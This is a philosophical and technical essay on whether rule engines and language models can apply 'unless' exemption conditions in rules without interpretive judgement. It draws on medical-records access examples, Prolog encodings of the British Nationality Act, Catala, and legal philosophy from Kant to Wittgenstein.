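# Can rule-based systems apply exemption conditions without interpretive judgement?

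## What an exemption condition is and what it takes to apply one

An exemption condition is the part of a rule that lifts a prohibition or duty when something is true. It usually follows "unless" or "except", as in "no one may sell this medicine except a pharmacist" or "no surgeon may operate unless the patient has agreed". Statutes, hospital policies and the terms of online services contain many such clauses, and many institutions now use software to apply them. Can software apply an exemption by checking alone, or must someone first interpret the condition and the facts? Legal philosophers debated the underlying issue long before software engineers faced it.

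Suppose an AI system controls access to medical records under a rule that no one may see a patient's record unless they are a registered clinician treating that patient or the patient has given informed consent. In case A, a registered nurse asks for the record of a patient she is treating. In case B, a registered doctor asks for the record of a neighbour who is not his patient. In case C, the requester has no clinical role and relies on a consent form that the patient signed while sedated. Most people would give the nurse access, refuse the doctor and want to know more about the consent form.

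### How a rule-based system decides

A rule-based system decides cases by applying stated rules to recorded facts. Security engineers use the term policy-as-code, which *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes as storing the rules as code and having a decision engine return "allow" or "deny" for each request. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, describe the steps for health records. One component intercepts the request and passes it to another, which fetches the relevant rules, looks up the attributes they mention (such as the requester's role or the status of a consent) and returns Permit or Deny. The first component then enforces the decision. In their design, a patient's consent is itself a record with three fields: the professional it concerns, the episode or document it covers, and its effect.

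For the medical-records rule, a programmer might write:

*permit(x, p) if [registered(x) and treats(x, p)] or consented(p, x); otherwise deny*

Here *x* is the requester, *p* is the patient, and "otherwise deny" is one way to render "unless". Every part of the line requires a mechanical check, a test in which recorded inputs and a stated procedure determine the result, so any two correct runs agree. The idea comes from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls a method mechanical if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". That last requirement is informal, and in 1936 Alan Turing replaced it with an exact notion, computability by the abstract machine now named after him. Looking up a name in a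 register and evaluating the "and" and the "or" easily meet this standard.

People agree on all of this, but they dispute how "her name is on the register and on the ward's treatment list" relates to "she is a registered clinician treating that patient".

### What "checking the condition" runs together

Applying an exemption condition involves deciding what the condition means, whether the recorded evidence is authentic, and whether that evidence shows that the condition holds in the case at hand.

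The rule looks so plain that it is easy to overlook the question of what it means. As worded, it bars the patient from her own record unless her request counts as consent. A program that denies access by default will apply it that way, though no sensible reader would. Muslim and Grégoire find a similar fault in an earlier consent system, which can shut out even the clinician who wrote the record, and they correct it with a fixed guarantee of access for authors and patients. The rule also doesn't specify whom the patient must have consented to. The programmer chose to tie consent to the particular requester in the line of code above, since the rule's wording doesn't settle the matter. Even "and" can need interpretation. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, borrow an example from Layman Allen and Charles Saxon: "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply".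 This could mean that either degree is enough or that both are required. A programmer has to choose between "and" and "or" to encode the rule, even though a human reader may never notice the ambiguity.

Engineers have good tools for checking authenticity, such as whether a register entry is genuine and current, or whether the patient herself signed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a format for "verifiable credentials", digital statements such as a licence whose authenticity and currency software can test. A draft of the standard, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The format has since become a full web standard, as W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) records. A valid credential establishes that a certain body issued a certain statement, but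 whoever relies on it still has to decide whether to trust that body and whether the statement satisfies the condition.

In case A, the only question is whether the register entry and the treatment list are genuine. Once that is established, there is nothing left to dispute. In case B, the doctor's registration is genuine, but it satisfies only half of the condition. A system that checked only the register would open the neighbour's file. A system that also checked the treatment list would rightly refuse access, but the doctor might object that he has been informally advising his neighbour about blood pressure, and answering that objection requires deciding what "treating" means.

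Case C is harder. The signature is authentic, and a signed form is evidence of consent, but whether it shows *informed* consent depends on what the patient could take in and how much understanding the word "informed" requires. Judging the evidence therefore also means interpreting the term. The three-slot consent record doesn't capture any of this, so directives from a sedated patient and an alert patient are identical inputs, and a mechanical check must treat them alike. The validation step that Muslim and Grégoire add catches directives that contradict or duplicate each other, but not this problem. A designer could add a fourth slot for sedation, but somebody would have to decide what to enter in it.

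### Subsumption and judgement

Philosophers of law call bringing a particular fact under a general term of a rule "subsumption", as in the step from "this patient signed this form" to "this patient has given informed consent". Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, place subsumption between establishing the facts and deriving the legal consequences. They observe that establishing facts is often a matter of probability and deriving consequences is mainly deduction, while classifying the facts under legal concepts relies on analogy, precedent, policy and the balancing of interests.

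A familiar model treats the whole decision as a syllogism, in which the applicable rule is the major premise, the relevant facts are the minor premise, and the decision follows. *On the Legal Syllogism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2019) sets out this model in order to attack it. In case A, the minor premise would be that this nurse is a registered clinician treating this patient. That premise is already in the rule's vocabulary, but the entries on the register and the ward list are not, so someone or something has to get from those entries to the premise.

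A further rule often settles whether a case falls under a general term. If the hospital has a rule that every nurse on the register counts as a clinician, deciding whether the nurse in case A is a clinician is a mechanical check. Judgement here means deciding whether a case falls under a general term when no further rule settles the matter. Case C requires judgement unless the hospital has a rule about sedated signatures, and a rule that mentioned "heavy" sedation would raise the same question about what counts as heavy.

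### Two senses of "interpretation"

Much of the disagreement about machines and rules comes from an ambiguity in the word "interpretation". In *Transparency and Doubt*, Dascal and Wroblewski (1988) distinguish a narrow sense, which means working out a meaning that is doubtful in the situation at hand, from a broad sense, which means any understanding of words, including the immediate understanding of a clear sentence. (They also recognise a still wider sense, not needed here, that covers works of art and other cultural objects.) Lawyers have traditionally used the narrow sense, hence the maxim *in claris non fit interpretatio* (clear texts need no interpretation).

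Dascal and Wroblewski defend an amended version of the maxim. They hold that a text is clear only relative to the situation in which it is used. A rule may fit the facts of one case "as a glove to a hand" and raise doubts that nobody foresaw in the next, a possibility that philosophers call open texture. The medical-records rule, for example, is clear for the nurse and doubtful for the sedated patient, although its wording is the same. Even in a clear case, in their view, the reader has to consider, however briefly, whether there is any reason not to take the words at face value.

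The Polish legal theorist Maciej Zieliński rejects the maxim that clear provisions need no interpretation, and holds that everything must be interpreted, however clear it looks. *Clara non sunt interpretanda vs. omnia sunt interpretanda* (Grabowski, 2015) recounts his dispute with Wróblewski's followers, and one of his examples concerns exemptions. An article of the 1969 Polish penal code said that whoever kills a man faces at least eight years in prison, or death. To spell out the norm behind this article, Zieliński has to add cases that other provisions treat separately, even though the article looks complete without them. These are the person acting in self-defence, the authorised executioner, the soldier in lawful combat and the mother who kills her child during labour.

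Zieliński also asks whose doubts count. A reader who understands nothing has no doubts, and so by the maxim would not need to interpret. Grabowski replies that Wróblewski meant the court's doubts, which is a fair answer for courts. The objection is stronger for software, because a program that compares database entries cannot doubt. If only doubt calls for interpretation, the claim that a program applies rules without interpretation is true of every program, good or bad. The claim is worth making only if it is about the doubts of the people who write the program or are responsible for what it does.

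In case A, the system can apply the exemption without interpretation in the narrow sense, because nobody doubts that a registered nurse on the ward is a clinician treating her patient. In the broad sense it cannot, because somebody understood "clinician" to include nurses and took the ward list to record who is "treating" whom. The facts, the program and the output are the same either way, so the two answers differ only over the meaning of "interpretation". Zieliński himself narrows this disagreement by conceding that once someone has fully interpreted a provision, a similar later case usually needs no fresh interpretation. A rule engine depends on this being true every time it runs. In case C there is real doubt, so someone has to interpret in either sense.

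### Rule engines and language models

A hand-coded rule engine contains only what its makers put into it. Janeček and Sartor describe two ways for such an engine to handle a general term, using the stock legal example of a park rule, "No vehicles in the park". The program can prompt a person to say, at the moment of decision, whether the device is a vehicle. Or an engineer can settle the question in advance with an extra rule, for instance that *x* is a vehicle if *x* is a bicycle. A person interprets the term either way, but the engineer's rule takes that power from the official who sees the case. For medical records, the engineer might write that a patient has consented if a signed form is on file. Case C then becomes trivial for the engine, and no one consults the clerk who might have noticed that the patient was barely awake. Janeček and Sartor report the same criticism in connection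 with a small boy's bicycle, namely that an overbroad rule is hard to set aside once it is in the system, unless someone has also built in a way to grant exceptions.

If a language model is given the medical-records rule in ordinary words, no one has to define "clinician" or choose a connective. The model takes the text of the rule and the request and generates a continuation that its training makes likely. If the input includes the nursing notes, that continuation may well be a refusal on the ground that the patient was sedated, even though no one created a field for sedation. But the same prompt can produce different answers, as Janeček and Sartor note. The model also has no information about the ward beyond what the text contains.

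A language model is a program, so its arithmetic is mechanical, and with the right settings two runs will agree. But that arithmetic is not a stated procedure for deciding whether a patient has given informed consent, so two models can disagree about case C without either making a calculation error. "Rule-based system" is therefore a misleading name for a model with a written policy, unless the term is explicitly defined to include such models.

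Rule-based systems and language models often work together. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model fills in a fixed template from the written policy, and a compiler with fixed rules then builds the code. The language model's help is needed, since an earlier translator without one found the right type of rule for only 33 to 74 per cent of sentences, depending on the dataset. But the translation can be wrong, for example when a sentence lets a user see a patient's identifier and the resulting code opens the whole record. Muslim and Grégoire also want language models kept out of the access decision itself, because the models' output is probabilistic, and they warn that an engine will precisely enforce a well-formed directive even if it is unintended.

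Zisad and Hasan (2026), in *LLMAC*, go further and use the model to make the decision. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small language model, on synthetic requests to a homework-management system with seven policies, and report 98.5 per cent accuracy, against 58.5 per cent for the best of three conventional methods. The decisions were yes-or-no, yet the weakest of the three methods scored 14.5 per cent, worse than tossing a coin, so the comparison is not very informative. More importantly, a program computed the correct answers from the policies, so the experiment measures how closely a model can reproduce the results of a mechanical check. It has no bearing on a case like C, for which no formula yields the correct answer.

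Four positions on the title question have serious defenders. The first, the deductive view, is that applying an exemption condition means drawing a conclusion from a rule and a statement of the facts, so a machine that has both in suitable form can do it. The second is that every application, however easy, requires judgement that no rule can supply. The third, more practical view is that machines should decide the clear cases and refer the rest to people. The fourth and most recent is that language models can do the interpreting.

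## The case that application is deduction

On the deductive view, applying a rule is nothing more than working through the legal syllogism, with the rule as major premise and the facts as minor premise. For the nurse in case A, the argument runs:

- *Every registered clinician who is treating a patient may see that patient's record.*
- *This nurse is a registered clinician who is treating this patient.*
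- *Therefore this nurse may see this patient's record.*

Logicians write the pattern as ∀x(Fx → Gx), Fa, therefore Ga. Nobody can accept the premises and reject the conclusion without contradiction, whatever F, G and *a* stand for. Because the step depends only on the form of the sentences, a program can carry it out by matching symbols. If applying an exemption condition involves nothing more, a program can do it without interpretive judgement.

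In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese reformer Cesare Beccaria argued that judges must follow this model. He thought a criminal judge should reason by syllogism from the general law and the act of the accused to freedom or punishment. He didn't want judges to interpret the law at all, because he feared that a defendant's fate would then depend on the judge's temper or digestion.

Two centuries later, the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave the model a formal theory. *Normative Systems* (1971) treats a body of law as a set of norms from which one can deduce, for each kind of case, whether an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The set has a gap if no answer follows for some kind of case, and it is inconsistent if incompatible answers follow. Even a set without gaps may leave a judge unable to classify an individual case. Alchourrón and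 Bulygin call this a gap of knowledge when she lacks facts about the case, and a gap of recognition when she has all the facts but the legal term is too vague to settle whether it covers them. The sedated patient's signature in case C leaves a gap of recognition, while a missing database entry leaves a gap of knowledge. Lawyers have long closed gaps of knowledge with presumptions about what to conclude when a fact is unproved.

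The Scottish philosopher Neil MacCormick defended a more limited claim in *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978). One of his main examples is a 1938 English case in which a man who had bought lemonade contaminated with carbolic acid won damages from the publican, though she was not to blame. MacCormick laid out the judgment against her as a chain of deductions from the seller's statutory duty. He did not think every case works like this. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) summarises his view as being that the syllogism is a "first-order" justification that suffices in clear cases, and that a judge needs a "second-order" justification where it fails. This is the version of the deductive view worth testing, since its defenders can accept that somebody must sometimes argue about the premises.

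### Where the exemption goes

"Unless" means roughly "if not", so "the hospital must refuse access unless the requester is exempt" becomes "if the requester is not exempt, the hospital must refuse access". That sentence covers only people who are not exempt. It does not imply that an exempt requester may see the record, since another rule, such as a court order sealing the file, may still forbid it. A programmer who writes "permit if exempt" has therefore added the assumption that no other rule forbids access.

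It also matters how anyone establishes that the requester is not exempt. Let A stand for a request, E for the exemption and C for refusal, and compare two ways of writing the rule:

- *If A and not E, then C.*
- *If A, then C, unless E is shown.*

Under both versions of the rule, a proven exemption (E) blocks refusal and a proven lack of one leads to refusal. They differ when nobody has shown whether the requester is exempt. The "and not E" version then yields no conclusion, because one of its conditions is still open, while the "unless" version yields refusal. Legal philosophers call a rule of the "unless" kind defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds by default until somebody shows an exception.

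The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought this contrast was less deep than it looks. He argued in "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991), and again in a later book review, *Allowing for Exceptions* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), that an exception is not logically distinct from the rule it qualifies. A drafter can write the exceptions to a speed limit into the rule itself, by requiring only people who are not driving to hospital while pregnant or ill to stay below 60 miles an hour. Sometimes whether a rule needs an exception depends only on vocabulary. "No fornication" needs no exception for married couples, because the word already excludes them. If Schauer is right, an exemption condition is just another condition in the major premise, and applying it requires no special kind of reasoning.

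Schauer also held that a judge who adds an exception when deciding a case changes the rule, and that she should do so only to avoid an absurd result. This suits the deductive view, because a machine that recognises only the written exemptions would be applying the rule faithfully, even when it turns away someone the drafters would have excused. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, objects that Schauer has defined exceptions out of existence, because recognising an exception leaves the rule unchanged. On a sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel", she counts the "unless" clause as part of the rule. Her example of a true exception is a doctor who goes in because someone behind the door is having a heart attack. Finkelstein and Schauer therefore agree about written exemption clauses, the kind that programmers encode, but disagree about unwritten exceptions.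 Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, develops a logic for rules that bind even though nobody can list all their exceptions.

Duarte d'Almeida thinks that Schauer's rewriting loses something even for written exceptions. In *A Proof-Based Account of Legal Exceptions* (2013) and a later book, he argues that an exception settles what has to be proved and by whom. Whoever relies on a prohibition must show that it covers the case, and whoever claims an exception must then prove it. Schauer found the argument convincing when he reviewed the book, and he illustrates it with two signs. "Keep off the grass" suggests that people there may do whatever no rule forbids, while "You are not authorized to walk on the grass", which Schauer remembers from his time in the army, suggests that they may do nothing without permission. Both signs forbid the same act, but they differ in what happens when nobody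 can prove anything.

In this account, no party has a legal obligation to discharge the burden of proof, a view that *Allowing For Exceptions* (Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books) attributes to Duarte d'Almeida. A party who proves nothing loses the benefit of the exception. The word "unless" does not always place the burden in the same way. A defendant who pleads self-defence may have to prove it, or may only have to raise it, after which the prosecution must disprove it. A programmer who finds "unless" in a rule needs to know which arrangement applies.

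Schauer's argument is strongest when all the facts are known, because both ways of writing the rule then always give the same result. A machine that works from records rarely has all the facts. It has to produce a decision even when entries are missing, so its code has to include the allocation of proof that Duarte d'Almeida describes.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) tested the deductive model by translating much of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen, into the logic behind the programming language Prolog. Each rule has the form "A if B and C and ...", and the program works backwards: to show A, it tries to show B and then C. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help.

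A sample consultation concerns a boy called Peter, born in May 1983. The user supplies every fact, and the program prompts for Peter's birthplace, his father's name and history, and whether Peter has ever renounced his citizenship. It derives that Peter is a British citizen under section 1(1), and on request it lists the rules and answers from which this follows.

Most of the Act's exceptions were easy to encode. Section 11(1) makes certain people citizens on the day the Act took effect, and section 11(2) removes some of them. Sergot and colleagues wrote a separate rule for who is "prevented by 11.2" and added "and not prevented by 11.2" to the main rule. The "not" is negation as failure, which counts a statement as false if every attempt to prove it from the recorded facts fails. If nothing on record places Peter in the excluded group, the program treats him as outside it. This is safe only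 under the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. Sergot and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail in law, where it is notoriously hard to find every provision that bears on a case.

The clause on abandoned babies was harder to translate into logic. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom is treated, "unless the contrary is shown", as born there to a parent who was a British citizen or settled in the country. The natural translation is that the baby is a citizen if it is *not* the case that she was *not* born to such a parent. In ordinary logic the two negations cancel out, so the clause would require proof of a qualifying parent, which an abandoned baby lacks.

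Treating both negations as failure to prove also gives the wrong result. If nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program cannot prove that she has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that she was not born to one. The contrary then counts as shown and the baby is not a citizen, which is plainly the opposite of what Parliament intended.

The outer "not" has to mean that nobody has shown something, and the inner "not" that something is false. The clause requires default reasoning, "infer P if you fail to show that P is false", which Prolog could not express directly. Sergot and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the inner negation with positive statements that somebody would have to prove. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK". "Not born to a qualifying parent" became a condition that holds only if the father and mother are both known and neither qualifies. A foundling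 with an unknown parent then becomes a citizen at once. When both parents are known, the user has to tell the program whether each was a citizen or settled, because there were too many possibilities to write out.

Citizenship by default is provisional. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. Ordinary deduction never does this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning that can lose conclusions when premises are added nonmonotonic. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act made no provision for a child who loses citizenship when the parents are identified, and they suspected that the drafters had not foreseen it. They also had to choose when a foundling becomes a citizen. The Act's wording points to the date of birth, but they chose the day of discovery because nobody can be expected to know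 when an abandoned baby was born.

These results are encouraging for the deductive view. A machine derived decisions from a real statute, including one of its most awkward "unless" clauses. But the programmers first had to interpret "unless the contrary is shown", in the narrow sense of working out what it meant, by comparing possible translations with the clause's apparent purpose. Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which allow rigorous proofs but cannot themselves be rigorously justified, and say they found the rules by trial and error. They stress that they tried only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning.

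### Four requests for a record

The medical-records rule needs only four lines in the same notation:

```
exempt(x, p)  if  registered(x) and treats(x, p)
exempt(x, p)  if  consented(p, x)
permit(x, p)  if  requests(x, p) and exempt(x, p)
refuse(x, p)  if  requests(x, p) and not exempt(x, p)
```

Here "not" is negation as failure, meaning that the program treats a condition as false if it cannot prove it. In case A, the register and the ward's treatment list establish *registered* and *treats* for the nurse, so she is exempt and the program permits access. In case B, the doctor is on the register, but the treatment list does not link him to his neighbour and no consent is on file. Both ways of proving an exemption fail, so the program refuses access. It infers that he is not treating her from the lack of an entry, which is reasonable only if the hospital keeps its list complete.

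Case C depends on whether anyone enters *consented* for the sedated patient. If a clerk does, the program permits access, and if not, it refuses. Both runs are flawless deductions. The hospital could take the decision away from the clerk by adding a definition:

```
consented(p, x)  if  signed(p, x) and not incapable(p)
```

If a nurse has recorded that the sedation left the patient incapable, the program now does not open the file. If nobody recorded it, the program treats the patient as capable by default and opens the file. So the definition contains a small exemption of its own.

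Now add a case D. A nurse is on the treatment list for the patient whose record she wants, but the hospital's copy of the professional register has no entry for her. Perhaps she qualified last week and the copy is out of date, or perhaps she never qualified. Under ordinary logic, neither "she is registered" nor "she is not registered" follows from the records, so the rule gives no answer. With negation as failure, the program refuses. But the programmer could have written the first line differently:

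```
exempt(x, p)  if  treats(x, p) and not struck_off(x)
```

This version treats anyone on the treatment list as registered unless there is a record of her removal from the register. It gives the same results as before in cases A and B, and it admits the nurse in case D. The wording of the hospital's rule fits both versions, so somebody has to weigh a delay in treatment against the risk that an impostor reads the file. The program then applies that person's choice whenever a record is missing. A programmer could instead have the system return "unknown" and call a supervisor, but that is also a choice about how to handle a missing record.

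Rules can also conflict. Suppose a court seals the record of the patient in case A. One rule now permits the nurse to see it and another forbids her. Classical logic allows any conclusion from a contradiction, so the programmer has to state which rule prevails. Lawyers routinely use such priorities, for example when they prefer a later statute to an earlier one or a specific provision to a general one. Once somebody has ranked the court order above the hospital's rule, the program refuses access.

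### Languages for statutes

Programmers can now use languages designed for this pattern of rule and exception. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language built on prioritised default logic, in which a programmer can rank default rules. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit on the sale of a home if the seller has owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and cancel the exemption for anyone who has used it within the past two years. Catala lets the code follow the statute's order, with the general case before the special cases, instead of the reverse order usual in programming, so a lawyer can compare the code with the statute paragraph by paragraph.

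The basic unit is a default with a list of exceptions. Heydari and Leowald describe how it works:

- If exactly one exception applies, its value is the answer.
- If two or more apply, the program reports a conflict.
- If no exception applies and the general condition holds, the answer is the default value.
- If no exception applies and the general condition fails, the result is empty.

They treat a conflict as a sign of ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a sign of a gap, much like the inconsistencies and gaps that Alchourrón and Bulygin defined. Programmers must take care even in simple cases. If a programmer made "treating clinician" and "patient has consented" two separate exceptions to a default of refusal, a treating nurse who also had the patient's consent would trigger a conflict, although both exceptions favour her. To avoid this, the programmer would have to join the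 exceptions with "or" or rank them.

While coding the rules for French family benefits in Catala, their programming language, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official software. They also proved that the core steps that turn Catala code into an executable program are correct. That proof starts from the code, so it doesn't show that the code matches the law. They intend Catala for what they call computational law, such as taxes and pensions, where they expect little need for judgement, and they acknowledge that no general system can yet sort real situations into legal categories. Even a tax rule can leave some interpretation to the programmer, who must decide how many days make up "two years" because Catala counts durations in days.

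Other languages deal more directly with missing facts and contested terms. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes PROLEG, which lets a programmer represent burdens of proof by giving a conclusion a default value even without evidence. It also describes s(LAW), which returns several answers when a term is ambiguous or an official has discretion. In case C, a program of this kind could return "permit" on one reading of "informed" and "refuse" on another. Sergot and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea for requirements such as good character, letting their program give the qualified answer that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. Somebody still has to decide whether Peter is of good character before he can have a passport.

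### Formally verified law

Heydari and Leowald propose adding language models to this tradition without giving up its guarantees. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language that extends Catala. A small separate program, the kernel, would then check the translation for errors of form and for properties it must have. For example, to check that a tax can never be negative, the kernel searches for an input that would make it negative. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every taxpayer. Unlike the language model, the kernel is deterministic, and nothing that fails its checks reaches the user.

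Open texture is the obvious worry, since a kernel can't prove that a scooter is or is not a "vehicle". One of Heydari and Leowald's two replies is that much of law consists of "bound determinations", such as deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules, which leave no room for competing readings. For example, under the German civil code, a period that runs from an event starts the following day, while one that runs from a named date starts on that date. The kernel can verify that exactly one of these rules applies to each input and that the deadline never falls before the trigger.

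Heydari and Leowald's other reply is that even an open-textured argument has a structure that a machine can check. In US constitutional law, courts consider five factors to decide whether an activity affects commerce between states enough for Congress to regulate it. One is whether the activity is economic. The kernel would check that the argument addresses all five factors in the right order and draws valid inferences from the answers. The language model would supply the answers, and they concede that no formal system can supply the judgement those answers require.

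The reply about bound determinations is right about eligibility rules with determinate terms, such as "eligible if over 65", but it doesn't extend to rules such as "eligible if of good character". The reply about structure identifies a real but smaller benefit. In case C, a structural check would ensure that somebody had asked whether the sedated patient understood the form, which the three-field consent record leaves out, but it would not ensure that the answer was right.

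Heydari and Leowald add that precedent shrinks the open area over time. If a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast and dangerous, a later court must also classify a motor scooter as a vehicle if it is dangerous for the same reason. Much of the common law works this way, but somebody has to recognise that the scooter presents the same danger, which is again subsumption. Settled classifications can also change. In an example they take from the legal philosopher John Horty, a US court of appeals treated an earlier decision as settling whether a dredge is a "vessel", and the Supreme Court then reversed the court of appeals.

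A further limit is what they call the specification gap. If the translation states the wrong rule, the kernel will verify a wrong conclusion. They propose to narrow the gap with worked examples from legal commentaries, automatically generated test cases and expert review of the code alongside the statute. As evidence that translation is feasible, they cite an experiment in which the language model GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8 per cent of the time. But syntactically valid code can still state the wrong rule, so this figure is little help in judging the size of the gap. They have not yet compared their design with existing systems.

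### Premises that logic cannot supply

The main objection to the deductive view applies to all these systems. They start from statements such as *treats(x, p)* and *consented(p, x)*, and logic guarantees only that if the statements are true, the conclusion is too. In case C, the clerk who enters *consented* has already decided the matter, and the remaining inference is trivial. Critics conclude that the difficult part of applying a rule is reaching the minor premise, which the syllogism assumes.

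The best reply is to define the terms. Sergot and colleagues replaced each general concept in the Nationality Act with more specific ones until they reached conditions that a user or a database could answer directly. A hospital can likewise define *registered* by a current entry in the professional register, *treats* by an entry on the treatment list, and *consented* by a signed form on file. A system can then deduce the minor premise from recorded institutional facts. Opponents answer that someone must still apply the definitions, which starts a regress, but there is little serious doubt about what counts as a current entry in a register.

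The reply succeeds completely for "registered". The regulator makes someone a registered nurse by entering her name in the register, so defining "registered" by that entry leaves nothing out. If the records are genuine and up to date, an exemption that depends only on such a status can be applied entirely by deduction.

"Treating" is different, because a doctor who rushes in from another ward to restart a patient's heart is treating him even if no one has updated the list. A definition that relies on the list is under-inclusive because it misses cases the rule's purpose covers. How much this matters depends on who made the rule. A hospital that wrote its own rule may define "treating" as "on the list" and accept some bad results for predictability. If the word comes from a statute, the hospital's definition is only its interpretation, and a court may reject it.

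"Informed consent" is the hardest condition to apply by this method. Unlike a signature, a patient's understanding is not an institutional fact, and an official cannot create it by recording it. If a hospital defines consent as a signed form, the check in case C will succeed regardless of what the patient understood.

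## The case that every application requires judgement

If a hospital defines "consented" as "signed a form", someone or something must still recognise that a particular sheet of paper is a signed form. Some philosophers conclude that every application of a rule, however easy, includes a step of judgement that no rule can supply. They have argued that applying rules by further rules would lead to an endless regress, that nobody can list a rule's exceptions in advance, and that applying the law means taking a position on what ought to happen. Writers on AI often treat these as one argument, although the three have different consequences for machines.

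### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of the regress argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant divided the work of a syllogism among three mental powers. As the introduction to an English edition of Kant's *Critique of Judgement* explains, the understanding supplies the major premise, judgement sees that the particular case comes under it, and reason draws the conclusion. Logic gives reason its rules. Kant asked whether logic could do the same for judgement, and he answered that it could not. Applied to the medical-records rule, his argument runs as follows:

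1. To apply a rule, someone must tell whether the case falls under it, for example whether this nurse is a registered clinician.
2. Suppose a second rule tells them how: a person is registered if the register holds a current entry for her.
3. To apply the second rule, someone must tell whether this entry is current and whether it is hers.
4. If that always took a further rule, the series would never end and nobody could apply any rule.
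5. People do apply rules.
6. So at some point they apply a rule without another rule to guide them.

Kant makes this argument in two sentences and leaves the endless series implicit. He calls the capacity in step 6 judgement, a "peculiar talent" that can be practised but not taught. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules, he says, and still blunder because he cannot tell whether a case falls under them. Examples sharpen judgement, he adds, but they seldom fit a rule exactly, and people who rely on them may come to use rules as mere formulas.

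The argument is valid and its premises are hard to deny, but it establishes only that the chain of rules stops somewhere. It leaves open whether the last step is difficult and whether only a mind can take it. Margolis, in *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh "Pragmatists"* (2013), observes that the regress did not trouble Kant. In Margolis's view, Kant could dismiss it only because he had a larger theory of how the mind's basic concepts apply to experience. A reader who rejects that theory still needs an account of how anyone gets from a rule to an action.

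### Wittgenstein on grasping a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein worked on this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose a new clerk has watched colleagues apply "registered clinicians may see the record" to a hundred nurses. She might think the rule has no end date, or that it applies only until the end of the year. Both readings fit everything she has seen. A colleague can explain which is right, but she could read the explanation in an odd way too. Section 201 begins with the conclusion that seems to follow, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because every action fits the rule on some reading. Every action could then also be made to break the rule, so it would make no sense to say that an action fits or breaks it.

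Wittgenstein goes on to call this reasoning a misunderstanding, though many quotations stop before that point. The mistake is to offer one interpretation after another, as if each were enough until someone thought of the next. He concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show it when they obey the rule or go against it in actual cases. He recommends keeping "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another. A walker who has learned to follow signposts usually goes the way one points without interpreting it. Training alone does not make this rule-following, because, as section 198 adds, a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of regularly using signposts.

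Johannessen, in *The Paradox in PU § 201*, describes Wittgenstein's target as the idea that an act of interpretation must always come between hearing words and using them. Saul Kripke had made the paradox famous in a 1982 book. According to Johannessen, most Wittgenstein scholars attacked Kripke, complaining that he had forgotten the second part of the section. McDowell (1984) resisted another sceptical reading, Crispin Wright's, which he thought would undermine even the ordinary idea that natural history describes facts. The dispute matters for machines because, if nothing counted as correct until people had ruled on it, nobody could call a program right or wrong about a new case.

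Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that §201 undermines itself and that readers should not take Wittgenstein to be opposing any definite view of rule-following. If Lane is right, neither supporters nor critics of automation can settle much by citing the section.

### Where the regress stops in a machine

Wittgenstein restricts "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another. In this sense, a programmer who turns the medical-records rule into code interprets it, even if she has no doubt what it means, but the computer that runs her code does not. Dascal and Wroblewski's narrow sense differs in that it depends on doubt, but in both senses the human contribution comes before the program runs.

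Kant's regress stops in the computer just as it does in the clerk. The program has a rule that an entry belongs to the nurse if the number on her card equals the number in the register. It has no further rule for telling whether two numbers are equal, because the circuits respond one way to matching signals and another way to different ones. The clerk has no further rule either. She looks at the two numbers and sees that they match. If the computer could not apply its rule without a further one, neither could the clerk.

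Deduction also leads to a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises and asks why he must accept the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion, and the Tortoise asks the same question again. Adding premises never gets him to the conclusion, because at some point he has to draw it. Computers still carry out deductions, and nobody thinks Carroll showed that they can't. The regress shows that neither people nor machines can apply rules using only more rules.

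A follower of Wittgenstein might object that the clerk and the circuits stop in different ways. The clerk can make a mistake and recognise it, whereas the circuits do whatever physics makes them do. Sections 193 and 194 support part of this objection. When people use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol for a certain pattern of movement, they treat that movement as fixed and forget that the real parts might bend, break or melt. Suppose a memory fault made the hospital's system open the neighbour's file in case B. Everyone would call this a malfunction, which they could do only because they had a standard for the system's behaviour that was separate from what it actually did. Kripke similarly argued that what a machine is supposed to compute depends on what its designers intended.

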